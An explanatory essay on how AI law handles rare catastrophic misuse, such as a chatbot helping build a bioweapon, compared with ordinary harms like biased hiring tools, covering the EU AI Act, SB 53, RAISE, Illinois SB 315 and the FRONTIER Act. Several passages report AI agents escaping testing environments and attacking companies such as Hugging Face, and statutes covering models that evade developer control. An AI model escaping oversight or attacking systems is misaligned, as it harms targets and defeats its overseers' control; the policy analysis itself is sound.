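# Writing AI law for rare, catastrophic misuse as well as ordinary use

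## Ordinary harms, rare catastrophes and the laws that address them

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) address two kinds of harm. Most cover ordinary use, such as a biased hiring tool, a lender's scoring system or a chatbot that talks to children. Since 2025 a few legislatures have also passed laws about events that may never happen, such as a person using an AI model to make a biological weapon or to mount a cyberattack that kills people or costs billions of dollars. Misuse means a person using an AI system to cause harm, as distinct from the system failing or acting on its own.

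News reports tend to call all of this "AI legislation". Curl and Rozenshtein, in *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), find the label too broad to be useful, because American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects as different as deepfakes and rogue AI systems. Two hypothetical cases show why one kind of law may not suit both ordinary harms and rare catastrophes.

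An employer's software scores 200,000 job applications a year and wrongly turns down 4,000 people who could have done the work. Each of them loses a moderate amount, perhaps a few weeks' pay, and the same thing happens the next year. Curl and Rozenshtein trace such errors to unrepresentative training data, prejudice in that data, or the objective the developer chose. Removing the tool has drawbacks too, since the employer would go back to human recruiters, who have their own biases and work more slowly.

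In the other case, millions of people use a general-purpose model for homework, computer code and letters. One of them wants to make a biological weapon but is stuck on a certain step, and the model explains how to do it. Every other conversation, that year and in the years before, is harmless.

### Frequency, severity and expected harm

The hiring tool causes frequent harms of low severity, while the model causes an enormous harm perhaps once. The two can be compared on one scale by their expected harm, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size.

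Suppose each wrongly rejected applicant loses $5,000 on average. If there are four thousand of them a year, they lose $20 million in total. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model gives decisive help to a successful attack, and that the attack would cost $20 billion, including a money value for the deaths. The expected loss from an attack is then also $20 million a year, so by this measure the two cases are equally bad.

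They would not seem equally bad to people living through them. Over ten years, the hiring tool causes about $200 million of damage, with little doubt about the total. The model causes no damage in about 99 decades out of 100, and $20 billion or more in the remaining one.

The probability is also unknown. If the true chance is 1 in 100 a year, the expected annual harm is $200 million; if it is 1 in 10,000, it is $2 million. Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to show which estimate is right, since the chance of such a run is about 90% in the first case and 99.9% in the second. A legislature that waits for enough evidence to tell will therefore wait a long time. With the hiring tool, an auditor can sample files and get a usable estimate within months.

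Tail risk is the part of total risk that comes from very unlikely, very large losses. The table covers the same general-purpose model and adds two kinds of misuse that are more common, again with invented figures.

| Misuse of one model | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small frauds | About 100 cases, near certain | $10,000 each | $1 million |
| A large theft from a company | 1 in 10 | $10 million | $1 million |
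| A biological attack | 1 in 1,000 | $20 billion | $20 million |

The expected loss is $22 million a year, and about 91% of it lies in the bottom row. Yet in roughly nine years out of ten the actual loss is $1 million, all of it from small frauds. A law based on a typical year's complaints would address fraud sensibly but miss most of the risk. Drafting from the bottom row instead would mean relying on a probability that could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and the arithmetic alone can't determine how much legal effort each row deserves.

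### Choices in drafting

A drafter has to decide what triggers a duty. A use-based rule applies to what people do with a system, such as screening job applicants. The best-known American example was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination. The state delayed the act and then replaced it with a law based on notices, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A model-based rule applies to the model or its developer, regardless of how customers use the model. American laws of this kind cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than a stated amount of computation, usually 10^26 arithmetic operations.

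A use-based rule works well enough for the hiring tool, because the employer knows that it is screening applicants and an inspector can ask to see the software. But a user who wants to build a biological weapon hides that purpose, and the developer may be the last party able to act beforehand. A duty on the model, however, also affects ordinary uses such as homework and letters. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly warn that restricting a model's offensive capabilities may degrade its beneficial ones.

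Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes the answer in advance, while a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves a judgement to whoever applies it. The threshold of 10^26 operations is a rule, and Colorado's "reasonable care" was a standard. Rules are easy to apply, but they can become outdated as technology changes, and companies can avoid them by staying just below a threshold. Standards can be adapted to the facts of each case, but a company may not know what a standard requires of it until a court or an agency has decided some cases.

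A rule for hiring is hard to write because people disagree about what a fair result is. Curl and Rozenshtein cite a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which exclude one another. For catastrophes, a numerical rule is easy enough to write, but a standard is less clear because a word like "reasonable" takes much of its meaning from decided cases, and there are none for AI catastrophes. Many provisions combine rules and standards. New York's 72-hour deadline for developers to report a serious incident is a rule, but it runs from when the developer reasonably believes that one has occurred, which is a standard.

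Lawmakers must also choose whether a law imposes duties before any harm, such as testing a model or publishing a safety plan, or makes someone pay afterwards. Liability after the event suits the hiring tool tolerably well, because there are victims every year, the damages are small enough to be paid, and the employer can change the software in response (although a rejected applicant may never learn why they were rejected). After a biological attack, a court judgment can't help the people who died, and the damages may exceed everything the developer owns. The state laws on frontier models mostly impose duties before harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York's law expressly gives private persons no right to sue under it and leaves enforcement to the state.

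### The laws and the federal bill

The European Union's AI Act, enacted in June 2024, contains both kinds of rule. It sets use-based duties for fields such as recruitment, and since August 2025 it has also imposed model-based duties on developers of general-purpose models. The heavier model-based duties apply to models that carry systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most powerful models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the European rules cover a broader range of models, risks and harms than those of any American state.

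California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American statute on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the statute protects employees who raise concerns.

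Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier*. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The amendments brought the text close to California's and removed a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026, and a week later the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit. Most businesses will never deal with either because, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains, buying an ordinary AI application does not in itself make a company a developer under the Act.

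Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It resembles the other two states' laws but adds yearly audits by independent third parties, which no state had required before, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the duty to have a safety framework in 2028 as well, but DLA Piper (2026) mentions a delay only for the audits. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, so a developer would find it hard to avoid all of them.

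As of 2 December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The leading House proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, large developers would publish safety frameworks and undergo audits. The very largest would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a licensed outside body that assesses a developer's safety measures. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to temporarily suspend or restrict a model in response to an imminent danger. The bill also provides for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The summary lists the California,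 New York and Illinois statutes as targets, but state rules on how people use and deploy AI would remain in force.

That text may not last. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a rewrite that would let state laws stand where they are more protective than the federal one. The full wording was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not endorsed the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Unless Congress acts before its term ends in early January, H.R. 9925 will lapse and a sponsor will have to reintroduce it in some form. Anthropic, one of the developers these laws cover, has been showing lawmakers a rival bill under which the Commerce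 Department would ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Trade Commission has since claimed, in a proposed policy statement, that federal rules override some of these laws. Neither the order nor the proposed statement is a statute, and privacy advocates dispute that the president or the Commission can preempt state laws on their own.

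### Why misuse became urgent in 2026

CSIS links the administration's growing concern to Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can exploit, across major operating systems without human help. This ability is not harmful in itself, because defenders can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, but it would let one malicious person do the work of a large, skilled team.

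The administration, which had campaigned against AI regulation, then briefly considered requiring government review before models could be released. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, described a process in which models are "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The June executive order set up only a voluntary scheme. By then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models, had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, as well as older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The government also used compulsion. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that barred everyone except US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as CNA reports. But the directive covered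 access to particular models, and standing duties to publish safety plans and report incidents still came from the states.

In July the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act cited a newer example. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, apparently referring to the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The attack was not strictly misuse, because the agents acted outside their developer's control and nobody had directed them at the target, but the bill covers such incidents as well as misuse.

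Both episodes concerned computer systems. The Illinois statute lists biological weapons first among the dangers it covers, but according to CSIS, a cyber capability changed minds in Washington. Voters' concerns are harder to determine. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites this figure as a sign of pressure on lawmakers. But the question combined AI with data centers, and some of those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

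## Whether laws written around ordinary uses can reach a catastrophe

A company trains a frontier model and sells it as a chatbot for office work. An accountancy firm buys access for its staff. Over three weeks, one employee asks the chatbot how to grow and spread a dangerous pathogen, and it answers as a specialist would. The company's terms of use forbid weapons work, but neither the company nor the firm knows about the conversations.

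The table shows who would owe a duty in this case under five sets of rules. Legislators wrote only the last set with general-purpose models in mind.

| Rules | Who owes a duty | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | The developer, but only if its sales material leaves high-risk uses open | Before sale, from December 2027 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Nobody | Never |
| Criminal law | The employee | Once he makes the weapon or tries to |
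| Negligence and product liability | Probably the developer | Before release, though a court rules on it only after an attack |
| EU AI Act, Chapter V | The developer | Before release and while the model is on sale, since August 2025 |

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's use-based duties fall mainly on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its provider, the company that puts it on the market, intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Employers, banks and public authorities work openly in these areas, and the annex does not list making weapons.

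Adding it would change little, because a system's status depends on its "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that this is the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is by definition a use outside that purpose. No provider intends its office chatbot to be used for biological weapons, so the employee's questions can't make the chatbot high-risk. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, but both definitions come from the Act itself.

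The Act can also move a provider's duties onto someone who changes a system's purpose. DLA Piper (2026) takes the view that the user of a multi-purpose tool determines its specific use, and may therefore take on the provider's obligations when that use is high-risk. The employee's use is not on the high-risk list, so he takes on none of these obligations. Even if it were, he would not write the required technical documentation for his own weapons project.

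The chatbot could qualify as high-risk indirectly. Under the draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales examples include them. If the company's brochure shows the chatbot ranking job applicants, the chatbot is high-risk because of hiring. Article 9 of the Act then requires the company to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well, and a regulator could argue that such misuse includes asking about pathogens.

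That would be a strange basis for protection against biological weapons. A rival could sell the same model, say in all its materials that it is not for hiring, and have no duties under these rules, even though its chatbot would give the employee the same answers.

### Colorado's decision-based statute

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a "consequential decision" about a person. These decisions concern education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

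The statute works as expected for the hiring tool. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the software. It must explain in plain language, within 30 days of a rejection, what part the software played, and the applicant can then ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The developer must describe the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses and limitations to the employer.

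None of this applies to the employee and his pathogen, because nobody is making a decision about a consumer and weapon-making is not one of the seven fields. The act also excludes chatbots that nobody markets or intends for consequential decisions, if an acceptable use policy prohibits using them for such decisions. The law firm ZwillGen concludes that most general-purpose chatbots will fall outside the act for this reason. The exclusion would hold even if the policy did not mention weapons.

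Colorado lost no protection against catastrophic misuse when it repealed its 2024 act. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) shows that the repealed act also covered only systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision. Neither version was meant to prevent a biological attack, so it would be unfair to call either defective for not covering one.

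But the reasoning behind the new act does not apply to catastrophes. Finnegan, another law firm, notes that in discrimination claims a developer is not liable when a customer uses the software in a way the developer did not intend. That is reasonable for hiring software, because the employer chose the use and a court can hold it responsible. In the chatbot case, the same principle would excuse the company best placed to act before the attack and leave only the attacker liable.

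### Criminal law

American federal law makes it a crime to develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon. The maximum sentence is life in prison, even for an attempt or a conspiracy. The employee therefore has a clear legal duty whether or not a chatbot is involved.

Criminal law may intervene too late to prevent an attack. To convict someone of an attempt, American courts require a "substantial step" towards the crime. Ordering equipment and a culture of the pathogen would probably be enough, while asking questions might not be. The police can arrest him before he attacks anyone only if they find out about him, and American law places no general duty on the company to report him. The threat of prison may also do little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

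The company has probably committed no crime. A person who helps with an offence is guilty only if he means to help. Federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the learner intends one. The company did not know what the user intended, and the chatbot is not a legal person. Because liability depends on knowledge, companies have an incentive not to review suspicious conversations, since a company that reviews them and reacts slowly runs more criminal risk than one that never reviews them.

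The result is much the same for computer intrusion. If the employee had asked for code to disable a hospital's network, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would punish him for intentionally damaging the hospital's computers. The Act would not apply to a developer that was unaware of what he was doing.

### Suing the developer

A negligence claim is more promising. The families of people killed in the attack would have to show that the developer owed them reasonable care and failed to provide it, and that this failure caused the deaths. They could argue that a careful developer would have tested the model for biological knowledge and trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

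The developer would answer that the employee's crime caused the deaths. Courts sometimes accept that a third person's crime breaks the chain of causation, but they are less willing when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Several frontier developers have published warnings about biological misuse of their own models, so they would find it hard to convince a jury that nobody could have foreseen it. The families would still need to prove that the attack would have failed without the chatbot's answers, which is difficult if the same facts were in a library.

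In a product liability claim, the families would argue that the chatbot's design was defective, and in many states they would have to identify a safer design that the developer could reasonably have used. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such a claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but the person who died in that case was the chatbot's user, not a stranger whom a user had attacked. In Europe, a revised directive treats software as a product, for goods that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

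The general law of negligence probably binds the developer before release, but no agency checks whether the developer complies, and no court has yet decided what reasonable care requires in a case like this one.

### Kolt's argument that law neglects tail events

The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that such gaps are part of a pattern in which AI regulation concentrates on immediate harms to individuals, such as biased lending, and neglects society-wide harms. He borrows the term "black swan" from Nassim Taleb, who used it for events that have an extreme impact and are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards.

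Kolt's first explanation is that lawmakers, like other people, tend to overlook rare events, and their usual methods of risk analysis encourage them to dismiss whatever is improbable or hard to measure. His second is that developers compete to release the most capable system and pay for only a fraction of the harm it may cause. His example is tools that write computer code. If such a tool introduces a security flaw, the people who suffer most are users of the finished software, who may never have heard of the tool. They would struggle to trace their loss to its developer, and some losses would be too large for any one company to compensate.

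Kolt then finds that the American and European proposals he examined dealt poorly with general-purpose systems, with the spread and malicious use of AI, and with gradual damage to social and political institutions. His evidence on malicious use is the most relevant to the chatbot. Only two of the 85 operative provisions in the draft EU Act he read mentioned malicious use. The draft also exempted systems built for scientific research, although researchers had already shown that a drug discovery model could be adapted to design 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours. He contrasts this with the strict controls that American agencies place on aircraft, dangerous pathogens and nuclear material.

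Kolt proposes five principles. Regulators should try to anticipate large-scale harm, use several unrelated methods so that one failure does not defeat them all, choose methods that can grow with the technology, keep testing new ones, and give more weight to worst-case outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. He says these principles are not a complete scheme.

Kolt's description of the drafts is more persuasive than his explanation for them. The first EU draft dates from April 2021, over a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. Its drafters may have left out general-purpose systems because few people were using them. That would be a failure to foresee a technology, and little evidence of how lawmakers treat rare disasters. "Black swan" is also a loose fit for the chatbot case. People have warned about AI and biological weapons for years, so a legislature can name that danger in a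 statute, which it couldn't do for an event nobody had imagined.

More recent evidence supports him in part. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined law and policy in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions addressed what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so, in the paper's words, "enforcement waits on harm". Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally required developers to evaluate their models. The sample excludes the United States and China, where most frontier models come from, so it can't show how common the gap is in the places best able to close it.

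### How the EU added Chapter V

Kolt records that the first draft of the EU's AI Act made no reference to general-purpose systems and that many commentators objected. The EU responded with a later draft that covered these systems, but only if someone might put them to a high-risk use, and even then it left out the duty to report serious incidents. It also exempted any provider whose instructions excluded all high-risk uses. Kolt complained that a manual "politely" telling users to stay away from sensitive settings would be enough to remove every obligation. The company in the chatbot case would have avoided these obligations by adding one sentence to its instructions.

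In 2023 the EU "scrambled", in CSIS's word, to adapt the Act to generative models in response to ChatGPT's success. The European Parliament voted in June for duties on what it called foundation models. In November France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties, partly to protect European developers. The negotiators compromised in December on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful. These duties became Chapter V of the Act.

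Under Chapter V, all providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation and give information to companies that build products on their models, with some exceptions for open-source releases. If a model has systemic risk (a broader idea than catastrophic risk in American statutes), its provider must also test it, including by trying to make it produce dangerous output. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

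In the chatbot case, the developer therefore has to examine the model's ability to help with biological weapons, and act on what it finds, before it sells anything. This duty applies even if the brochure mentions only letters and spreadsheets, or the employee hides his purpose. Being based in California doesn't exempt the developer, because Article 2 applies to providers wherever they are established (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

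The duty also stays with the laboratory if another company builds the chatbot. Kolt had worried that the earlier drafts would move responsibility from well-funded laboratories to smaller firms without safety teams. If an office software firm licenses the model and adds its own interface, Chapter V still requires the laboratory to test the model.

Chapter V does not guarantee that the chatbot will refuse. Testers may miss the phrasing that the employee tries, and the Act leaves the provider considerable room to decide how much to reduce a risk. Chapter V also covers only general-purpose models. The drug-discovery model that produced the chemical agents was a specialised tool, so a law aimed at large general models would probably not have covered it.

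### The case for regulating uses and strengthening defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that no model is safe or dangerous in itself. Their example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The text may look just like an honest marketing email, since the harm lies in the link and the sender's plan, so a model that only writes the text lacks the information to distinguish them. They conclude that the main defences should be elsewhere, for instance in email filters and web browsers. Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues more broadly for resilience, meaning that society should get better at withstanding attacks, whatever tools the attackers use.

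This is partly true of the chatbot. A student, a brewer and a terrorist would ask many of the same questions about growing bacteria, and the employee could split his project into pieces that each look innocent. If the chatbot refused, he might turn to a model that anyone can download and modify, whose developer can't monitor him. Even then, companies that sell synthetic DNA could check what their customers order, and hospitals could detect an outbreak early. A legislature could require both without mentioning AI.

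The other half of the advice, to regulate uses, helps much less here. The employee's use is already a serious crime, so prohibiting it again would add little. In this case, then, regulating uses means strengthening defences.

The argument from context is also weaker for long conversations than for single messages. The company that runs the chatbot can see three weeks of questions together, so it often has some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing. The developer can also test in advance whether a model can guide someone with little training through every stage of a weapons project. Schwab and colleagues point out that such capabilities come from training, carry over to every product built on the model, and are not visible from any single application. An inspector who studied only the accountancy firm's use of the chatbot, for example, would find nothing wrong.

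A more practical argument for regulating use comes from Anton Leicht, a policy analyst. Schwab and colleagues report his view that countries without a frontier developer can't realistically control how American companies build their models and should concentrate on how people deploy them. That may be sound advice for many governments, but it depends on their lack of power over developers, so it applies much less to California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters.

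### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

Governor Newsom faced the same choice in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047. According to CSIS, the bill would have put duties on developers, companies that supply computing power, and auditors. It also would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which went well beyond anything the EU had considered in negotiating its AI Act.

In his veto message, Newsom accepted that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to how the bill chose its targets. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public false confidence because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. It also applied regardless of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. As a result, he wrote, it would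 place strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

Newsom's test of high-risk deployment misclassifies the chatbot. An accountancy firm is not a high-risk environment, and the employee's questions involve no critical decision by the system and no sensitive data. The test would therefore put the chatbot in the lenient category and hospital software and credit scoring in the strict one, even though all three might use the same model. Its criteria suit harms that come from relying on a system in an important setting, but the harm here comes from knowledge that the user can take elsewhere.

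The objection about size is stronger. Kolt's example of the drug-discovery model supports it, since a specialised model can be dangerous in one field without being large. But this is a reason to cover more models, and it doesn't show that a legislature should regulate uses instead.

Newsom has since moved some way towards the bill he rejected. In 2025 he signed SB 53, also a model-based law. *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026) reports that on 18 September he asked two state agencies how to require a "kill switch", outside safety evaluators at AI companies and independent verification of safety frameworks. He wanted their recommendations by 16 November, possibly as the basis for a special session of the legislature. Cyberattacks by AI agents that had escaped from testing prompted the order; no one had misused a chatbot. These attacks do not prove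 that the veto was wrong in 2024, when there were no such incidents to point to, but SB 53 and the order make it harder to cite Newsom as an opponent of model-based rules.

### Two kinds of rule in force together

The EU's two kinds of rule now run on different timetables because the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for Annex III uses such as employment, education and credit moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review sets out, and those for AI inside regulated products moved to August 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, the duties were postponed because late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

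The Omnibus did not suspend Chapter V. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that duties the amendments do not specifically address keep their dates, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, adds that nothing already in force was rolled back. For now, the AI Act obliges the chatbot's developer to consider biological misuse, while an employer in Paris can rank applicants by software without the Act's high-risk duties, though discrimination and data protection law still apply. The high-risk duties were delayed because the detailed standards they depend on, which cover many different products, were unfinished, not because lawmakers decided that catastrophes matter more.

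The same regulation shows that drafters can extend a use-based law beyond intended purpose. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems that providers intend for this, as well as other systems if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. When judging those measures, regulators must consider foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around the safeguards. An image generator sold for advertising can therefore fall under the ban because of what its users do with it.

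A legislature could copy this wording to cover help with biological weapons, which would bring the office chatbot within a use-based law. Enforcement would be harder, however. An inspector can check an image generator by typing a request and looking at the result, but judging whether instructions for a weapon would work requires rare expertise, and a full laboratory test would be dangerous.

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would divide the two kinds of rule between the federal government and the states. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, section 9 would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. A savings clause, which lists what a federal law leaves alone, would protect state rules on use and deployment, generally applicable laws,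 laws for minors, and the states' rules on their own purchases and use of AI.

Colorado's act and ordinary criminal and negligence law would survive, but in the chatbot case these laws do the least before an attack. The chatbot's developer does have state duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents, but federal duties would replace them. If a later Congress or Commerce Department weakened the federal duties, a state could still prosecute the employee and hear the families' lawsuits, but it could not impose its own requirement that the developer publish a safety framework.

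The border between the two categories is also uncertain. Suppose a state required every company with a public chatbot to block instructions for biological weapons. A company could argue that this is a new duty on developers concerning catastrophic risk. The state could reply that it is regulating deployment, and that blocking answers is not transparency, auditing or incident reporting. The state seems to have the better argument under the summary's wording, but a court would decide on the text of the statute. Trahan's November outline would make the question less important because it would leave more protective state laws in place.

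## Defining a catastrophe in statutory language

California, New York and Illinois base frontier developers' main duties on the term "catastrophic risk", and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. If a danger falls outside the definition, a developer can leave it out of its safety framework. The wording comes from California's SB 53. New York's amended RAISE Act has an identical definition, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. An Illinois General Assembly bill repeats most of it word for word.

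SB 53 attaches further conditions to its thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work with a frontier model must materially contribute to the harm. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

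### SB 53 phrase by phrase

"Foreseeable" excludes dangers nobody could reasonably have anticipated. It still covers biological misuse, since developers already test for it. "Material" excludes trivial risks, but the statute sets no numerical threshold below which a developer can ignore a risk.

The definition applies to the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, which is much broader than selling it. "Storage" covers the theft of a model from a poorly guarded server, and "use" covers whatever the developer does with a model before releasing it.

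"Materially contribute" is easier to satisfy than "cause". In the office chatbot case, the employee causes the deaths, but the chatbot's instructions could still be a material contribution. New York's original bill had a stricter test for cases where a person came between the model and the harm. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor", and the person's conduct had to be foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of them. An attack by one terrorist among millions of customers is hardly a probable consequence of selling a chatbot, so a developer could have argued that the bill didn't cover most deliberate misuse. Gluck notes that the amendments removed both phrases.

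Deaths and serious injuries appear to count towards one total, which must exceed 50, so thirty deaths and 21 serious injuries would be enough. SB 53 does not define "serious injury", so a court would have to decide whether, for example, a week in hospital counts.

Property can be tangible or intangible, so it includes stolen money and probably destroyed data. A fall in share value does not count. If a cyberattack costs a listed company $200 million in repairs and its shares lose $5 billion the next day, only the $200 million counts. Lost business is harder to classify, because a hospital group that cancels a month of operations may lose a lot of revenue without losing much property.

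A "single incident" requirement works well for a pathogen, because one release can infect people in many countries for months and still be one incident. But it fits repeated misuse poorly. If five people each use the same model's advice to kill 20 others, 100 people die, but probably in five incidents that are each too small to meet the definition.

The list of things the model must do narrows the definition more than any other part. It omits conventional explosives and political disinformation. More surprisingly, it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A hacker who directs a model step by step and causes $5 billion of damage with the code it writes is plainly misusing it, but he seems to fall outside SB 53 unless the model also evades someone's control.

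Three exclusions narrow the definition further. The first covers information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its own model by showing that a rival's gives the same answer. A developer could argue that everything its chatbot told the employee was in scientific journals. The state could answer that journal articles are not similar in form to three weeks of tutoring, with corrections when an experiment goes wrong.

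The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, such as a military cyber operation. This exclusion does not mention state or foreign governments, or federal officials who break the law. Finally, the definition excludes cases where a model works with other software but does not materially contribute to the harm. If a criminal's malware uses a chatbot only to translate the ransom note, this exclusion probably protects the chatbot's developer.

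### Other definitions

The table compares SB 53 with earlier and rival texts. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Text | Deaths or injuries | Financial loss | Counted over | Ways the harm can arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, "critical harm" (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million or more | No single-incident limit | CBRN weapon; cyberattack on critical infrastructure; crime by a model with limited oversight; other harms of comparable severity |
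| RAISE as first passed, "critical harm" (2025) | 100 or more | $1 billion or more | No single-incident limit | CBRN weapon; crime by a model without meaningful human intervention |
| SB 53 and RAISE as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | One incident | CBRN weapon; cyberattack or listed crime by an unsupervised model; evading control |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | One incident | As SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons |
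| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Unclear from press accounts | Biological weapon; cyberattack; evading control |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries | $1 billion, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | One event or any 12 months | Any, if a frontier model causes the harm |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | No number | No number | No limit | Serious effects on the market, health, safety, security, rights or society |

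SB 1047's last category, harms of "comparable severity", would have let the state act on dangers the bill did not list. Its successors gave up that flexibility to make it clearer which harms the law covers. New York's amendments broadened the definition by halving the casualty threshold, but narrowed it by counting only casualties from a single incident.

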